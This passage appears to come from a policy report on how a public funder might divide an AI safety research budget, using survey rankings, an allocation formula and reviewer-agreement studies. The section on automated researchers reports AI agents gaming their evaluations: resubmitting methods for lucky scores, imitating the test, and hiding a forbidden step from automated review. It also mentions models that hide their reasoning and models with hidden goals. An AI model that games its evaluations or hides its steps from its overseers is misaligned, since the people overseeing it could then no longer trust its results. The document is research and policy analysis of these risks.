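| 74 | Why oversized networks can still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to favor | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The experts clearly preferred practical testing to theory, but the exact order of the areas means little. An average of about five people rated each area. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. Since people rated fields they had chosen themselves, the ranking may also partly reflect how enthusiastic researchers in each field are about their own work. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 29 areas for lack of ratings, including everything on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability,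 and a funder shouldn't mistake their absence for a low score.

Neither statement covered whether companies would do the work anyway. This matters for jailbreaks, which ranked 51st even though Ren and colleagues found that more capable models are no better at resisting them. A funder looking for work that would not otherwise get done might rank jailbreaks much higher than these experts did.

The survey also identifies nine areas that experts considered important but doubted $10 million would advance. The gap was widest for controlling access to a model's weights, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The nine also include securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and getting a model to reveal what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work probably needs larger and longer programs, which governments are well placed to fund.

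That may be right, but the survey asked only about $10 million, so a low score could also mean that experts don't know what would help at any price. More money would probably improve access control, because banks and armed forces already buy similar protection. It is less clear that more funding would help people find out what a model knows, because nobody has a reliable method to scale up yet.

### An allocation rule

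To get the most out of a fixed budget, a funder should divide it so that an extra dollar would produce the same net reduction in expected risk in every line of research it funds. The funder should count only the effects of research that would not have happened without its money.

A simple formula for the risk that a line removes is

*R* = *k* × √(*a* × *x*)

Here *x* is the line's budget in millions of dollars, and *a* is the fraction of it that buys additional research. *k* is how much the first $1 million of additional research would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, measured in chances in a million. The square root represents diminishing returns, so a line needs four times the money to achieve twice as much.

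Under this formula, the next $1 million removes about *k*√*a* ÷ (2√*x*). That amount is the same for every line when each line's budget is proportional to *a* × *k*². The example below uses invented numbers to divide $100 million among five lines.

| Line of research | *k* | *a* | Budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 6 | 0.50 | 18 |
| Containing AI agents that may be hostile | 6 | 0.75 | 27 |
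| Detecting hidden goals from a model's internal activity | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Training methods for alignment | 10 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 5 | 0.60 | 15 |

Together the five funding lines lower the risk by 100 in a million, and another $1 million spent on any of them would lower it by about 0.5 in a million more. Research on training methods is the most effective of the five when it would not have happened otherwise, but it gets only a fifth of the money because four-fifths of the funder's spending on it pays for work that companies or others would have done anyway.

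Changing one assumption at a time gives these budgets, in millions of dollars:

| Assumption | Testing | Containing agents | Hidden goals | Training | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 27 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Companies take up containment, so its *a* falls to 0.25 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| Training methods also advance capability, which halves their *k* | 21.2 | 31.8 | 23.5 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
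| Protecting weights achieves nothing below $40 million | 12.7 | 19.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 40.0 |

The last row needs a separate calculation because the rule applies only when every dollar does some good. The funder has to compare paying the full $40 million with paying nothing. The portfolio removes 95.9 chances in a million if the funder pays and 92.2 if it drops the line, so it should pay. If the minimum were $60 million, paying it would reduce the portfolio's total to 88.3, and the funder should leave the line to someone with a larger budget. Access control may be a real case of this kind.

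A funder can do fairly well without very accurate estimates. If it ignored the formula and gave each line $20 million, the portfolio would still remove 99.5 chances in a million in the starting case. Putting all $100 million into containing agents would remove only 52. Officials should therefore worry more about leaving out a good line than about whether a line gets $18 million or $22 million.

A funder can use the same rule to set the total. With these numbers, quadrupling the budget to $400 million would halve what the next $1 million achieves. The funder should stop adding money when the next $1 million could do more good elsewhere, such as in vaccine research, and the total may be nowhere near a third of its AI budget.

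The formula leaves out timing, which may matter as much as the shares. In Gan's model of a frontier company, doing extra safety research early, with resources taken from serving customers, came within 0.91 percentage points of the best policy tested that could also cut capability research. If this carries over to public grants, a funder should spend more in the first years of a program than in the last. But Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on safety research's share of computing power rather than the amount, so the model may undervalue later work on larger computers.

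### How well anyone can judge a proposal

Nobody can measure *k* directly, so funders have to rely on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often experienced safety researchers agree about which proposals are best. An AI model wrote proposals in response to research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with the other pair's, so two researchers who had persuaded each other didn't count as agreeing.

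Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on those at 77 percent.

AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and most models were close to chance. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the time. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. An agency short of reviewers could use a model to summarize safety proposals, but shouldn't yet use one to rank them.

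These figures measure agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. All the proposals came from one model, which may have made them harder to tell apart than real applications. The results still count against NSF's decision to let program officers skip panel discussions, although the rise from 53 to 68 percent reflects both discussion and the removal of less confident answers. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

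Reviewers agreed most when the gap in quality between proposals seemed large. A funder could therefore use reviewers to pick out the clearly strong and clearly weak proposals, then choose among the rest by lottery or by what the portfolio lacks.

### Why to spread the money

Diminishing returns are one reason to fund several lines of research, and the risk that a whole approach may fail is another. Suppose two methods each have a 50 percent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. If both depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50 percent, and the second method adds no protection.

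A funder can use Stirling's diversity measure, *D*, to detect a portfolio that looks varied but depends on one assumption. For each pair of research lines, the funder multiplies the two lines' shares of the money by each other and by how different the lines are (*d*, from 0 to 1). *D* is the sum of these products.

Of the five lines above, testing, containing agents and training all depend largely on people judging a model by what it writes and does. Detecting hidden goals depends on the model's internal activity, and protecting weights depends on neither. Suppose *d* is 0.2 for any pair of the three lines that depend on outputs, and 0.8 for every other pair. The table compares the starting portfolio with two others. One uses the allocation rule to divide all $100 million among those three lines, and the other splits the money equally among all five. Risk is again in chances in a million.

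| Portfolio | *D* | Risk removed if outputs are informative | Risk removed if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lines, starting budgets | 0.234 | 100 | 35 |
| Three lines that depend on outputs | 0.066 | 81 | 0 |
| Five lines, $20 million each | 0.248 | 99.5 | 37 |

The last column assumes that the three lines achieve nothing if models can hide what they are doing, which is probably too pessimistic. Changing the larger value of *d* from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the starting portfolio's score to 0.156, still more than twice the score of the three-line portfolio.

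A funder shouldn't try to maximize *D*, though, because funding a bad idea that nobody else has tried can also raise it. *D* is more useful as a check after the funder has set the budgets. If *D* is low, officials should ask which assumption the lines share and how they would find out if it were wrong.

### When companies change course

The assumption about outputs appears to be weakening. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to people than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings are a good reason to fund methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

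Funders of interpretability research still have to choose which methods to support. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved toward work that should help safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior they don't put into words and investigating why Claude misbehaved in recent incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

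A public funder could draw two opposite conclusions from this. If the people who know the subject best have turned to other work, full explanation may be less promising than it seemed, which lowers *k*. But if companies are leaving the subject, more of any public money spent on it will be additional, which raises *a*. Suppose officials lower *k* by a third and raise *a* from 0.4 to 0.8. Then *a* × *k*² falls by only 11 percent, so the line should keep nearly all its money. If they instead decide that the teams moved because they needed quick results, and so leave *k* unchanged, *a* × *k*² doubles.

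The survey gives some support to the companies' choice. Experts ranked research on validating and applying interpretability methods 13th and the analysis of individual features and circuits 60th. But they disagreed more about features and circuits than about almost any other area, so a funder that dropped that work entirely because of its low average would overlook strong support from some experts.

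Public grants often last three to five years, so they are a poor way to fund research meant to help within 18 months. By the time a university has hired a student and published a paper, AI companies may have changed priorities twice. It makes more sense for public funders to sustain some long-term work and share any quick results with the companies.

### People or computing power

A funder also has to divide each line's money between people and computers, and AI agents are changing what each can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked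 the score and tried again.

The best methods closed 26 percent (sycophancy) to 96 percent (exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

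The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. A full run by five agents cost at most $960, less than one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the chips used for training. In an earlier experiment on a different problem, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agents' work, or $22 an hour with training included. At that rate, a full run would cost $5,280.

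Checking the results could easily cost more than producing them. If a researcher paid $150 an hour spent half an hour on each of 150 methods, checking would cost $11,250. Some checking is necessary because agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, building training data to imitate the test, or hiding a forbidden step from the automated review. They also found that when agents developed methods using a single test, those methods didn't carry over to other tests.

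For problems with several good tests, a funder should therefore move money from experimenters to computing power, and pay people to write the tests and check the winners. Public money is particularly useful for the tests, because any company can use them but few would pay for them. Cheap agents also weaken the case for grants for research on training methods, since a company can run the search itself. If *a* for training methods fell from 0.20 to 0.05, their budget in the example would fall from $20 million to $5.9 million. If agents also made each dollar twice as effective, doubling *k*, the two changes would cancel out.

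The case for agents is much weaker on questions where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, such as whether a future model has goals of its own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. The low scores on TASTE support this worry, because a model that can't recognize a good proposal is unlikely to notice that a whole research program has gone wrong.

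These problems still need people, who are in short supply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Automating the measurable problems would free some researchers for the others, so a funder that buys more computing power shouldn't assume it can train fewer students.

### Matching instruments to lines

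Each of the five lines suits a different way of paying.

| Line of research | Suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Long grants, with shared computing | Somebody has to keep the tests current, and the tests need access to large models |
| Containing agents | Program-manager awards | A manager can pay one team to attack what another builds |
| Detecting hidden goals | Program-manager awards for rival methods, then a prize | A separate team can plant goals in models and score the entries |
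| Training methods | Shared computing and a few small grants | Agents can do much of the search, and companies have reasons to pay for the rest |
| Protecting weights | One large contract, paid in stages | Several small awards might achieve nothing |

Grants suit open-ended work, including replicating other people's experiments. They can also pay salaries, which shared computing can't. Of the 31 survey respondents who prioritized anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented researchers.

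A program manager can make the most difference where experts disagree. O'Brien and colleagues' survey respondents disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify, the idea behind Britain's Safeguarded AI program. The area's average scores were middling because some respondents rated it very highly and others very poorly. A panel that averaged such scores would probably reject a proposal in this area, but a program manager could fund it for a year to see whether it works.

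Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes, along with advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. A prize largely avoids relabelling, because the funder pays only for a result. Suppose ten teams each spend $1 million pursuing a $5 million prize. The funder gets $10 million of research for half the price, and pays nothing if every team fails. Some teams will duplicate one another's work, though, and they must all find the $1 million themselves, which favors companies over universities. The scoring must also be very hard to game, since agents can now try 150 ways to win. A prize for detecting hidden goals should deduct points for false accusations and use models that no entrant has seen.

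Shared computing works best when researchers have ideas and salaries but can't afford the experiments. One respondent to the survey worried that research on forecasting new abilities could help companies build them, and suggested giving independent and academic researchers access to the newest models. Shared computing doesn't provide that access by itself, because the companies control the models. Tools similar to those for monitoring AI agents could also be used to watch people, and respondents wanted projects whose monitoring the government wouldn't directly control.

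### Safeguards for the funder

A funder with this much discretion could still call almost anything safety research. It can make that harder by publishing each year how much of its funding goes to safety, in dollars as well as percentages, so that a cut to capability research doesn't look like an increase in safety funding. It should report figures under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety research, and keep both definitions fixed for several years. People outside the agency should classify the grants, using reports on finished projects as well as abstracts, because relabelling is easier to spot once the work is done. Companies could do something similar. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how Anthropic allocates its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures.

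The funder should also publish its reasons for dividing the budget as it did. A few pages would be enough to list the lines of research it considered, its rough ranges for *k* and *a*, and what would have changed its mind. Nobody should treat the ranges as measurements, but a reader could see, for example, that the budget for training methods depends on the funder's belief that companies would neglect them. If a company then announced a large program in that area, the funder would have to explain why it was still funding this work.

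Outside reviewers should look at the whole portfolio, since reviewers of single proposals can't see what is missing. Some should come from outside the fields that receive the money. Only one person in the survey reported working mainly for a government, and the survey received too few ratings to rank any area of fairness or privacy. A panel chosen in the same way would probably overlook those areas. Company advisers can explain which problems they see, but the funder should publish their advice and make sure they can't block a subject.

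Stopping rules work best when officials write them before awarding any money, because nobody yet has a project to defend. A funder could commit to reviewing a line of research if companies begin to pay for most of it, if general capability gains alone start to raise scores on its tests, if teams miss two milestones in a row, or if the results help attackers more than defenders. In the last case, the funder should be able to stop work at once. In the others, it can usually let grants run out, which protects students and avoids fights over cancellation.

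Long grants make a portfolio slow to change. If a funder spends $20 million a year on one research area through five-year grants, and a fifth of them end each year, it frees only $4 million annually. Cutting the area's budget to $6 million a year would take about three and a half years, compared with about two if the grants lasted three years. A funder that expects to change its mind could keep long grants for students and for work that no company wants, and use shorter ones where companies are moving fast.
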